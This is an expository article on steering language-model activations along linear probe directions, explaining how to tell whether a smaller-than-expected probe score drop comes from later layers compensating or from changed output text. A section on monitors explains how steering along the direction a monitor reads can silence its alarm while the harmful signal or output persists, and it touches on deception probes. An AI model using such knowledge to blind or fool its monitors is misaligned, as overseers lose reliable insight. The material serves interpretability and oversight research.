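# Telling compensation from content change when a language model is steered along a probe direction

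## What a lowered probe score can mean

A linear probe is a small classifier that converts a language model's internal activity into a single score for one concept, such as sadness or deception. Researchers use probes to observe a model while it runs. They also use a probe's direction for activation steering, in which they push the model's internal activity along or against that direction and observe the effect on its output. When an experimenter steers against a probe's direction and then reads the same probe, the score often falls by less than the push alone would lower it.

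Suppose a user tells a chat model that her dog died this morning. An experimenter has a sadness probe for this model, and at every step of the reply he changes the model's activations by an amount that should lower the sadness score by 4 units. He measures the score a few layers later and averages it over the reply. The average has fallen by only 1.5 units, which leaves a difference of 2.5 to explain.

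The layers after the edit may have restored some of the sadness signal, or the edit may have led the model to write a different reply whose words themselves score higher on the probe. A fall of 1.5 is consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it holds a long vector of numbers, and a stack of layers refines that vector one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector as a "residual stream", a channel through which the layers of a transformer (the standard design for language models) pass information to one another. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it:

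h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information only from the current position and earlier ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time. The vector h at a particular layer and position is called an activation.

Since layers only add to the stream, anything one layer writes stays there until another layer writes something that cancels it. The whole push of 4 should therefore have reached the later layer. Because 2.5 units are missing, either something must have added to the sadness score on the way, or the stream must have started from different words.

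After its last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one. To produce another token, the software appends the chosen one to the input and runs the model again (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An edit that changes a single early token therefore changes the input to every later step, and the rest of the reply may be completely different.

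### How a probe finds its direction

Alain and Bengio introduced the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. The method has changed little since then. An experimenter runs the model on labeled texts (sad, not sad) and saves the activations from one layer. The experimenter then fits a vector of weights and a constant, usually by logistic regression, so that the score, which is the weighted sum of the activations plus the constant, is high for the sad texts and low for the others. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) train their probes this way on activations from the middle of the model. In the simplest version, they average the score over all tokens of a prompt and flag the prompt as a possible request for help with a cyberattack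 if the average is above a threshold.

A probe direction can also be computed from averages instead of fitted. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, then over all the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then projected out the directions along which emotionally neutral text varies most. For the word "sad", this produces a sadness vector, and projecting an activation onto it gives a reading.

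Either way, the result is a direction. The probe direction w is this direction scaled to length one, and the probe score of an activation h is the projection w·h. Logistic regression also adds a constant, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

### Ways to intervene

Steering by addition replaces h with h + αw, where the size of α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets the direction. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses a probe's weights to score a trait such as risk-seeking, then scales the same direction to length one and adds a multiple of it to push the model towards or away from the trait. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. The experimenter also has to decide at which tokens to add the vector. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds it at every token the model generates, while Zhu and Zhu (2026),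 in *One Token Can Be Enough*, study edits that stop soon after the reply begins, sometimes after a single token.

Removing a direction by projection, also called directional ablation, replaces h with h − (w·h)w. This sets the score to zero at the point of the edit, whatever it was before. Zhu and Zhu point out that this is still an addition along the direction, with a strength that depends on the activation. For example, a token that scored 7 is shifted by −7 along w, and one that scored 1 is shifted by −1.

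Activation patching uses activations that the model itself produced. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with two similar prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the second, replacing chosen activations with the saved ones, and checks how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris. Patching one component at a time shows which parts of the model carry the difference between the two prompts.

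All of these edits can be applied while the model writes freely or while it processes a text the experimenter has fixed. In the second case, called teacher forcing, the experimenter feeds the model a stored text token by token and ignores the tokens it would have picked itself. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) runs stored responses back through the models this way. In the dog example, the experimenter would take the reply the model wrote without any edit and pass it through the model again with the edit switched on, so that the words are identical in both conditions.

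### Direct shift and offset

The direct shift is the change in probe score that the edit produces if nothing else in the model responds. When w has length one, adding αw changes the score by α, because w·w = 1. In the opening case, α is −4. If the experimenter computes scores with the classifier's raw weight vector, and that vector has length 0.5, the same edit lowers the scores by only 2, and he will see a shortfall caused by the scaling rather than by the model.

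The offset is what the direct shift leaves unexplained:

offset = observed change − direct shift = (−1.5) − (−4) = +2.5

Under a downward push, a positive offset means that the score fell by less than the edit alone would have lowered it, and a negative offset means that it fell by more. For an ablation, the experimenter has to compute the direct shift separately for each token, because it equals the negative of that token's original score. If an edit ends early, the direct shift is zero for the tokens that follow. For example, when the experimenter steers only the last token of the prompt, any change in the score over the reply counts entirely as offset.

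### Compensation

Compensation is the part of the offset that later layers produce on an unchanged text, by writing the signal back along the probe direction. They can do this by applying the same rule they apply without the push, so the model doesn't have to detect the interference or resist it. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components clear space in the residual stream by reading information and writing out its negative. Suppose one such component always writes minus a quarter of the sadness score it reads. On an unedited token with a score of 8, it writes −2, and the score ends at 6. After a push of −4, it reads a score of 4 and writes −1, and the score ends at 3. The push therefore lowers the final score by 3 instead of 4.

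Heimersheim and Nanda describe a related but more dramatic effect, usually called self-repair, in which backup components take over the function of components that an experimenter has disabled. Fading should be distinguished from both. Later layers keep adding to the stream, so the same 4 units make up a smaller and smaller share of it, and the effect of the edit can shrink even though no component specifically opposes it.

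Whether compensation can show up depends on where the experimenter reads the score. An edit at the output of layer 20 affects only the layers above 20, at the same token and at later ones. In a fixed-text run with a single hook layer (the layer whose output is edited), the score at that layer changes by exactly the direct shift, because the activations arriving there depend only on the text and the layers below, which the edit doesn't change. If the score falls by less than that when the model writes freely, the new text is responsible.

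### Content change

Content change is a difference in what the generated text says, judged without using the edited activations. A person or a separate model can judge it by comparing the replies with and without steering. The edited probe score can't be used for this because it already includes the shift added by steering.

A steered model may write different words, which produce different activations. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret their emotion vectors as tracking the emotion relevant at each point in the text rather than a lasting mood of the model. On this reading, a reply with different sentences would score differently even without steering. This change in content can increase or decrease the offset.

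Suppose the steered model answers the grieving user with cheerful advice about choosing a puppy. Those words score low on sadness and add to the fall, so the total might be 5.5, an offset of −1.5. If the model instead tells her at length not to cry, grieve or blame herself, a reader could well find the reply less mournful than the original, but the probe may score it higher because it is full of words about mourning. The text then cancels part of the push, which looks just like compensation in the averaged score.

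Compensation and content change can also happen at once. If later layers add back 2 units while a more cheerful text removes 2, the offset is zero and the model appears not to have responded to the edit. The size of an offset alone is therefore weak evidence about either process. A fixed-text run removes the wording change from the comparison, and swapping the two replies between the edited and unedited models measures how much each process contributes.

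However, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) stress in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that a model can reach the same answer by a different computation, so unchanged text doesn't show that the computation is unchanged. In one of their set-ups, they alter the activation at a token the model has already written but leave the visible token alone, so the text and the internal state disagree.

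### Two results that imitate an answer

Sometimes the score falls by the full 4 units and stays down. This may mean that the edit removed the sadness and no layer restored it, but the model may also hold the same information along other directions. The offset would miss any recovery there, since it measures only change along w. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which steers a model's arithmetic along a probe direction for the carried digit, likewise warns that a test that edits one token at one layer would miss a mechanism spread over several tokens, layers or nonlinear features. A logistic-regression probe can also learn anything that correlates with its label, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes. The score of a sadness probe that has mostly learned to recognise stories about funerals can therefore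 fall while the model's representation of sadness stays the same. Finding out whether the information survives requires separate tests, with new probes and with tasks that need it.

The other misleading case is damage. A strong push can move activations so far from their normal range that the model starts to repeat itself or to produce nonsense. The text has certainly changed, and the sadness score has changed with it, but so would the score of nearly any other probe. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) makes the point about its own automatic checks, whose labels mean nothing on broken text. Experimenters have a few ways to catch this:

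- *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* repeats its steering with random directions at right angles to the probe direction, to find out how much a push of that kind does on its own.
- *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) measures the coherence of the text together with the trait that it steers.
- Someone with several emotion directions, such as the eight in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), can look at whether sadness moved while fear and disgust stayed put, or whether all of them moved together.

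### Monitors and safeguards

Probes are attractive as monitors because the model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own small calculation. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that emotion probes could monitor a model in real time. A strong reading of desperation or anger could then trigger extra scrutiny or an intervention to calm the model's internal state.

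The problem of the missing 2.5 units also affects that last idea. If the calming intervention pushes along the direction that the monitor reads, the edit itself lowers the monitor's score, before anything else in the model has responded. When the alarm stops, the operator has learned only that the edit took place. Later layers may have restored the signal after the layer the monitor reads, or the model may still be producing the same harmful text. A monitor that reads only the user's prompt, like those of Kramár and colleagues, doesn't have to account for content change, because steering can't change text the model didn't write. A monitor on the model's own output has to account for both content change and compensation.

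Deception probes have an additional ambiguity. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes fitted only on contexts in which the model is expected to answer truthfully. In all of those examples, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so the data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned to detect. A change in the probe's score under steering could therefore reflect a change in either one.

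Several groups now propose interventions on activations as safeguards in themselves. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents steering as a defence against malicious system prompts. *CounterSteer* (2026) edits the activations of text returned by external tools to suppress instructions that an attacker has hidden there. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) caps activations along a direction associated with the model's usual assistant persona, to stop the model drifting into another persona during a long conversation.

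When a safeguard steers a model along a probe direction and the score falls by less than the push, the right response depends on the cause. If later layers are writing the signal back, the operator might push harder or edit at more layers. If the shortfall comes from the wording of the model's output, the safeguard may already be working. For example, a model that has become more honest might spend a paragraph explaining how a scam works, and a deception probe might well score that paragraph high. Pushing harder then doesn't help, and it brings the model closer to producing broken text.

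## Choosing the direction, the edit and its strength

The size of an offset depends on which direction the experimenter chooses, how they apply it and how strongly. A mistake in any of these choices can create or hide a shortfall even when no layer has counteracted the edit and the text has barely changed.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

Training a probe finds the weights that best separate the two classes of text. Some of those weights may have nothing to do with the concept and only cancel noise.

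Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Sad texts average 2 units higher than other texts on the first coordinate and the same on the second. Formality is unrelated to sadness, but it moves both coordinates up or down together, so that within each class each coordinate has a variance of 5 and the two have a covariance of 4. The first coordinate alone is a noisy guide, because a high value may only mean that the text is formal. A good probe therefore subtracts most of the second coordinate:

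difference between class means: Δμ = (2, 0)

probe weights: w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ ∝ (5, −4), or (0.78, −0.62) at length one

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. If both classes are bell-shaped, this probe scores a random sad text above a random other text 85% of the time, against 74% for the mean difference. (This percentage, written as a fraction, is the AUROC, a common measure of how well a probe separates two classes. Chance is 0.5.)

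Haufe and colleagues (2014), who worked on brain recordings, called the weights a filter and distinguished them from the pattern, which is how the signal appears in the data. Multiplying the filter by the covariance of all the data gives the pattern. With equal numbers of sad and other texts, the covariance matrix has rows (6, 4) and (4, 5), and multiplying it by the filter (5, −4) gives (14, 0). The pattern lies entirely along the first coordinate, like the mean difference, even though the filter has a large negative weight on the second.

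A push of −4 along the filter changes the activation by (−3.12, +2.50). If later layers read sadness from the first coordinate, the value they read falls by 3.12 while the second coordinate rises, a combination that natural text rarely produces. A push of −4 along the mean difference lowers the first coordinate by the full 4 and does not change the second.

The mismatch also affects the bookkeeping. When the experimenter pushes by α along a unit vector u and reads along another unit vector w, the direct shift is

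direct shift = α(w·u)

In this example, the cosine of the angle between the probe direction w and the mean-difference direction u is w·u = 0.78, so a push of −4 along u lowers the probe score by only 3.12. An experimenter who expected a drop of 4 would wrongly report the missing 0.88 as compensation.

Projecting out the filter makes the probe score zero for every text, but 1.25 of the 2 units between the class means remain at right angles to the filter. Projecting out the mean difference removes the whole gap. However, the mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If the sad stories are also longer, the vector includes length.

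Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the best direction for each job in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They built a continuous series of directions between the filter and the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ corrects strongly for within-class variation, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. They tested how well each direction separated true from false answers, or positive from negative reviews, and how far adding it moved the model's preference between such answers or words. A stronger push also has larger side effects, so they compared all directions at strengths that changed next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences by the same amount.

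Probing worked best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. In a sweep over layers, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probing direction in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, steering along the direction at λ = τ moved the answers only 21 to 64% as far as steering along the mean difference did.

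For sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the mean difference, but the probe had used up to 120 words of each review, while steering acted on a prompt made from the first 24. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short texts for both, the effect of the direction at λ = τ fell from 76–100% of the mean difference's effect to 22–54%. An intermediate direction had outperformed the mean difference by 27–56% in the original set-up, but with matched texts that gain remained only in Qwen. The evidence for a split between reading and steering is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular method of finding the best steering vector.

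Most of the steering results follow from the angle between the directions. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push lying along the mean difference moves the model. This assumption predicted the shape of the steering curve well in all six combinations of model and concept (correlations of 0.91 to 1.00). Near the probe end, the cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46. At these cosines, a push of −4 along the mean difference directly shifts the probe score by −1.0 to −1.8.

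This evidence is limited because the study computed its probes from the formula above instead of training them, and a logistic regression trained on few examples can give a different direction. The study also measured shifts in preference, and a direction can move the margin between two answers without changing which one the model gives.

The probe direction and the mean difference nearly coincide in some models but not in others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that its logistic-regression directions for honesty and compassion lie close to the mean difference at every layer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the cosine between a correctness probe and the corresponding mean difference is only 0.10. An experimenter should compute this cosine, which takes one line of code, before choosing either vector.

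### Four edits and their direct shifts

The table lists the four common edits along a unit vector w. The last two columns give the direct shift for tokens with scores of 8 and 1, using a subtraction of 4, a target of 2 and a cap of 4.

| Edit | New activation | Direct shift | Score of 8 | Score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed amount α | h − αw | −α | −4 | −4 |
| Project the direction out | h − (w·h)w | −(w·h) | −8 | −1 |
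| Set the score to a target t | h + (t − w·h)w | t − w·h | −6 | +1 |
| Cap the score at c | h − max(0, w·h − c)w | −max(0, w·h − c) | −4 | 0 |

Subtraction is the easiest edit to interpret when the model writes freely. Its direct shift is −4 on any text, so the experimenter can compute the offset without knowing which words the model chose. The experimenter can also run a dose-response test by raising α in steps and observing how the behaviour changes. Subtraction can show that a push along w is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the model relies on w without the push.

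Projecting the direction out tests that reliance. If the model needs the signal along w, removing it should weaken the behaviour. But a score of zero may not mean the concept is absent. If sad texts average 10 and neutral texts average 6, zero lies well below both, and the edit moves a typical neutral token by 6, more than the 4 needed to make a typical sad token neutral.

Setting the score to a target avoids this, because the experimenter can choose the neutral average. It also gives every edited token the same score at the hook layer. If the scores at a later layer still rise and fall with the original ones on a fixed text, something other than the edited score must have carried the information there. One side effect, shown in the table, is that the edit raises the score of any token already below the target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*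 avoids the equivalent problem by editing only tokens on the wrong side of the probe's decision boundary m. When steering towards honesty, it raises scores below m to the target and leaves those above m unchanged. A variant reflects the score across the boundary by adding 2α(m − w·h), so tokens furthest on the wrong side move the most.

Both selective edits preserved the models' general abilities better than a uniform push did, and they caused much less repetition in long conversations. Because they make fewer unnecessary changes, they also cause less damage that an experimenter could mistake for a change in content.

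A cap limits only extreme values, which makes it attractive as a safeguard. It is less informative as an experiment, because it may not directly shift many of the tokens, and averaging over the whole reply then dilutes the effect. The experimenter should analyse the capped tokens separately. If no token reached the cap, an unchanged reply is no evidence about the direction.

For every edit except subtraction, the direct shift also changes when the model writes a different text. Suppose the original reply has an average score of 5 at the hook layer, and the steered reply has an average score of 3 before the edit acts on it. Projecting out w then has a direct shift of −5 on the original text but only −3 on the new one. The code that applies the edit should therefore save each token's score before and after the edit. If there are edits at many layers, it has to save these scores at each one,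 since each edit also acts on the effects of earlier edits.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

An independent researcher compared three uses of a direction on four model families: detecting a behaviour, steering it by adding the direction, and suppressing it by projecting the direction out. The behaviours were refusal and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The researcher computed directions both from class means and by logistic regression.

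Nearly all the directions detected the behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Projecting out a direction to suppress the behaviour was far less reliable. In Llama-3, projecting out either the mean-difference or the logistic-regression direction reduced refusal, but only the mean difference reduced sycophancy. In Gemma-2, projecting out the mean difference raised refusal by 3 percentage points, while projecting out the logistic-regression direction lowered it. In Mistral, the mean difference detected refusal no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.49), and projecting out the logistic-regression direction failed to suppress refusal at three of four training checkpoints.

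The author's explanation is that some mean differences consist largely of a confound, such as formality or sentence length, so projecting them out deletes the confound and leaves the cause of the behaviour in place. To correct for this, the author "whitened" the vector by removing the direction along which activations varied most within each class and recomputing the mean difference. In Gemma-2, the whitened direction had a cosine of 0.54 with the original. Projecting it out lowered refusal by 17 percentage points, whereas projecting out the original raised refusal by 3.

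Under the resulting rule, the author uses the plain mean difference if its cosine with the whitened one is at least 0.80, and the whitened one otherwise. The author then projects out the chosen direction and accepts it only if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero on the expected side. Of the 22 cells in the test, 17 had a direction that silenced the behaviour. The rule found one in all 17 and flagged the other 5. But the author set the threshold on the same data, so this result doesn't test the rule on new cases. The work is also by one person and covers only two behaviours.

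The Gemma-2 result is compatible with the mean difference's advantage in steering if a mean difference can contain both the cause of a behaviour and a confound. Steering along this mixture still moves the cause to some extent, whereas projecting the mixture out may remove mostly the confound. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar in Gemma-3, where the mean difference included a large component that helped with neither probing nor steering.

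A silencing test may also fail because later layers rebuild the signal after the edit removes it, as the independent author acknowledges. In that case the model did use the direction, and reading the later layers during a fixed-text run could reveal the rebuilt signal.

### Setting the strength

A push of 4 means little without knowing how much the score varies naturally. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* scales its steering vector so that a coefficient of 1 shifts activations by the gap between the two class means along the probe direction. For its target edit, it sets the target to the desired class's mean plus a chosen number of that class's standard deviations.

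In the dog example, suppose tokens in sad replies average 6 on the sadness probe, tokens in neutral replies average 2, and each group has a standard deviation of 1.5. A push of −4 moves the average sad token to the neutral average. A push of −12 moves it to −6, more than five standard deviations below the neutral average, and the model's behavior there is poor evidence about ordinary sadness. The standard deviation should be calculated from individual tokens because the edit acts on tokens, and scores averaged over whole replies vary less.

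Natural variation also differs between directions. In the two-coordinate example, the standard deviation within a class is 2.24 along the mean difference but only 1.05 along the probe direction, so a push of 4 is 1.8 standard deviations along the mean difference and 3.8 along the probe direction. The gap arises because members of the same class tend to vary little along a good probe's direction. Steering along a probe direction will therefore often leave the normal range with a smaller push than steering along the mean difference.

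Raw steering strengths also can't safely be compared across models. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Scaling each push to the length of the activation wasn't enough to fix this. In Gemma, a push of one tenth of that length had a side effect about 100 times larger than the intended effect, so they used one hundredth instead. Edits can also be much larger than natural changes in function-vector steering, which adds a vector that makes the model perform a whole task.

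It is best to run several strengths, starting with zero. A zero-strength edit should reproduce the unedited output exactly, and if it doesn't, there is a bug in the code. If a later component removes a fixed fraction of the score it receives, doubling the strength will double the offset. An offset that suddenly grows at one strength suggests another cause, such as a different reply or broken text.

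### Random and orthogonal directions

To find out how much of an effect is specific to the sadness direction w, the experimenter needs to repeat the run with other directions of the same length. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is already almost orthogonal to w (with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with w is typically about 0.016), and subtracting its component along w makes it exactly orthogonal. Pushing along it then has no direct effect on the probe score, so any change in the score at a later layer is all offset. Suppose a push of −4 along w lowers the later score by 3, an offset of +1, and orthogonal pushes of the same size lower it by 1 on average. The +1 then combines a general disturbance that lowers the score with some process that raises it more.

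The control needs several random directions, because any single one may happen to affect something important or nothing at all. If the edit's size depends on the token, the control must also match its displacement at each token. Edits of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, because models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. A useful second comparison is to match the side effect on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

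Their experiment on trivia questions shows how much this control can matter. On questions that the three models answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering towards "unknown" raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, against 7, 9 and 1 for a random direction with the same side effect. The direction therefore had a clear effect on abstention. On other questions, where the model's main answer was wrong but another sampled answer was right, the same steering corrected 11, 3 and 3% of the answers. The random direction corrected 6, 6 and 9%, so Sadeghi and Becker attributed the corrections to small pushes on answers that were nearly tied. Without the control, the corrections might have looked like the recovery of hidden knowledge.

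### Two signals that could be read but not steered

When someone adds two numbers by hand, a column that reaches 10 or more sends a carry into the next one. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* trained probes for these carries in two training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and then tried to reverse a carry. It set the score along the carry direction u to the average score of the opposite class:

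h′ = h + (μ_opposite − u·h)u

The test used 73 problems on which reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. Each edit was compared with edits along three random control directions, orthogonal to u and with the same displacement. The test measured how much each edit changed the model's log probability for the altered answer relative to the true one, with the answer tokens held fixed. Compared with the controls, editing along the carry direction changed this relative log probability by 0.004 nats at the earlier training stage (95% interval −0.003 to 0.012) and by −0.002 nats at the final one (−0.009 to 0.005). Both intervals are narrow and include zero, so any average effect of these edits was tiny.

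Part of this failure may come from a weak signal. Averaged over layers, the probe recognised incoming carries with 71 to 74% accuracy at the end of the prompt, where always guessing the more common answer gives 57%. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, where the experiment also applied the edit, accuracy was only 57 to 61%. But a more flexible method, which learned to swap a subspace covering about half of the activation's dimensions between problems, produced the predicted answer in only 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 test pairs.

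*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studied a direction for correctness in Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. On a synthetic logic task, a probe predicted from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the eventual answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. The author then tried to raise the success rate by steering, and chose the direction in seven ways:

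- the weights of a probe
- the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers
- a version of the probe direction with its strength rescaled
- the gradient of a probe's score
- three small trained modules, of which one came from a classifier, one learned to favour the correct answer on fixed text, and one learned by reinforcement from the reward for whole answers

None of them consistently improved success on held-out questions. The module trained with reinforcement learning shows why the random control was necessary. On 12 held-out tasks, its success rate was 0.479, compared with 0.438 without steering, but a random direction of the same size reached 0.458, about half of that gain.

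This null result is weaker than the one for carries. Several of the tests used only six tasks, and the edits acted on a single token of the prompt. The edits were also very small. For the unit-length directions, the strongest edit changed each coordinate by only about 0.0003 on average. The experiment provides no evidence that these directions control correctness, but it could easily have missed an effect that needed a larger edit.

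In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a broader search in a 3-million-parameter model, small enough to examine in detail. They trained it on an arithmetic puzzle that let it abandon a line of search and return to an earlier state. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. The team steered with probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In the main tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 problems. The mean difference corrected 5 and spoiled 4, while probe steering across all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, so it wasn't simply too weak to have an effect.

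Correctness may be a poor property to steer. A probe for it might detect the consequences of good reasoning, such as a promising intermediate result, and adding the probe direction to the activation wouldn't carry out the missing reasoning steps.

### The subspace illusion

A direction may change the output as predicted without being the one the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied patching along a direction, which replaces only the component of an activation along some vector v with the component from another run.

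Imagine an activation with two coordinates. The first differs between the two runs, −1 in one and +1 in the other, but no later part of the model uses it. The second strongly affects the output, but it is 0 in both runs. Makelov and colleagues called the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Now take v halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2. The two runs differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds √2·v, which is (1, 1):

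(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The dormant coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, and the output changes. One half of v supplied the difference between the runs, and the other half supplied the effect on the output. An experimenter who sees that v differs between the runs and controls the output may wrongly conclude that it carries the relevant information. Makelov and colleagues found examples in real models, in a task about identifying people in a sentence and in the recall of facts. To detect the problem, they removed the part of v that later weights ignore and patched along the rest. If the effect disappears, the original direction had worked through the illusion.

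In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that reasonable and even desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the proposed check can reject directions that most researchers would accept. They also argued that the examples in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what should count as an illusion. It doesn't change the arithmetic above, so an edit could still work through a route that ordinary text doesn't use.

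A probe direction can have the same problem, because probe training favors any coordinate that differs between the classes, whether or not later layers use it. This can also distort a measurement of compensation. If much of the sadness direction is causally disconnected, a push along it has little effect on later layers, and the score stays down by nearly the full amount. The offset is then close to zero, but only because the edit barely changed the signal the model uses.

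## Swapping texts to separate wording from internal state

After choosing a direction, an edit and a strength, the experimenter can trace the missing 2.5 units with two replies and four readings. He has the model answer the grieving user once without the edit (reply x0) and once with it (reply x1). He then feeds each reply back through the model token by token, once with the edit off and once with it on, and averages the probe score over the reply at a layer after the hook layer. Each mean is written S(text, edit off or on), so S(x0, on) is the mean score for x0 with the edit on.

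S(x0, off) and S(x1, on) reproduce what happened when the model wrote freely. The text swap gives S(x0, on) and S(x1, off), which pair each reply with the internal state that didn't produce it.

### Four readings of the opening case

Suppose the four readings in the dog example are as follows.

| | Edit off | Edit on | Change due to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x0, written without the edit | 3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
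| x1, written with the edit | 4.2 | 1.5 | −2.7 |
| Change due to the text | +1.2 | +1.0 | |

Four quantities follow from the table and the direct shift of −4:

fixed-text effect = S(x0, on) − S(x0, off) = 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5

compensation = fixed-text effect − direct shift = −2.5 − (−4) = +1.5

content effect = S(x1, off) − S(x0, off) = 4.2 − 3.0 = +1.2

interaction = S(x1, on) − S(x1, off) − S(x0, on) + S(x0, off) = 1.5 − 4.2 − 0.5 + 3.0 = −0.2

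Together with the direct shift, they add up to the change that the experimenter first saw:

total = −4 + 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = −1.5

So the later layers restored 1.5 units, and the wording of the new reply raised the score by another 1.2. An operator who attributed the whole 2.5-unit shortfall to the later layers would overestimate compensation by two thirds. To find which components restored the 1.5 units, they would need to measure the fixed text layer by layer.

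The interaction of −0.2 means that the edit lowers the score slightly more on the new reply, x1 (by 2.7), than on the old one, x0 (by 2.5). Since the direct shift is −4 on both, the later layers restored 1.3 units on x1 and 1.5 on x0.

That interpretation holds only for an edit that subtracts the same amount everywhere. In the earlier example, the direct shift from projecting the direction out was −5 on the original reply and −3 on the steered one. Even if no layer compensates on either text, the interaction is +2, because the edit had less to remove from the steered reply. For such edits, the experimenter has to subtract each text's direct shift before comparing the two rows.

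The content effect shows that the words of x1 raise the probe's sadness score by 1.2. Testing whether a reader would find the reply sadder requires a measure that doesn't use the probe.

Generation already supplies two of the cells, so the swap needs only two more passes through the model. The experimenter should store the token IDs, because re-tokenizing saved text can produce different tokens. The edit should also be applied at the same positions as during generation, including any in the prompt. If rerunning x1 with the edit on doesn't reproduce the scores from generation, apart from rounding, then either the tokens or the edit positions don't match.

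### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call this kind of comparison causal mediation analysis. It splits the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The natural direct effect is what the drug would do if each patient took only as much aspirin as she would without the drug. The natural indirect effect is what would happen if she didn't take the drug but took as much aspirin as she would have with it.

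In the dog example, the edit is the drug, the text is the aspirin and the probe score is the patient's health:

natural direct effect = S(x0, on) − S(x0, off) = −2.5

natural indirect effect = S(x1, off) − S(x0, off) = +1.2

The term "natural direct effect" can be misleading, because it means the whole fixed-text effect, which includes both the direct shift of −4 and the compensation of +1.5.

These two effects sum to −1.3, while the total is −1.5. The difference of −0.2 is the interaction, and an analyst who wants two numbers that add up to the total must assign it to one effect or divide it between them. Switching the edit on first and then changing the text gives −2.5 for the edit and +1.0 for the text, which *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) calls the "pure direct" and "total indirect" effects. Changing the text first gives −2.7 for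 the edit and +1.2 for the text, which the same paper calls the "total direct" and "pure indirect" effects. *Identification of causal direct-indirect effects without untestable assumptions* (2020) averages over both orders, which here gives −2.6 for the edit and +1.1 for the text.

The order hardly matters when the interaction is −0.2, but it can matter a great deal when the interaction is larger. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without the aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, her entire recovery is interaction, and the whole effect is attributed to whichever change is made second. Reporting all four cells, with the interaction as a separate number, is safer.

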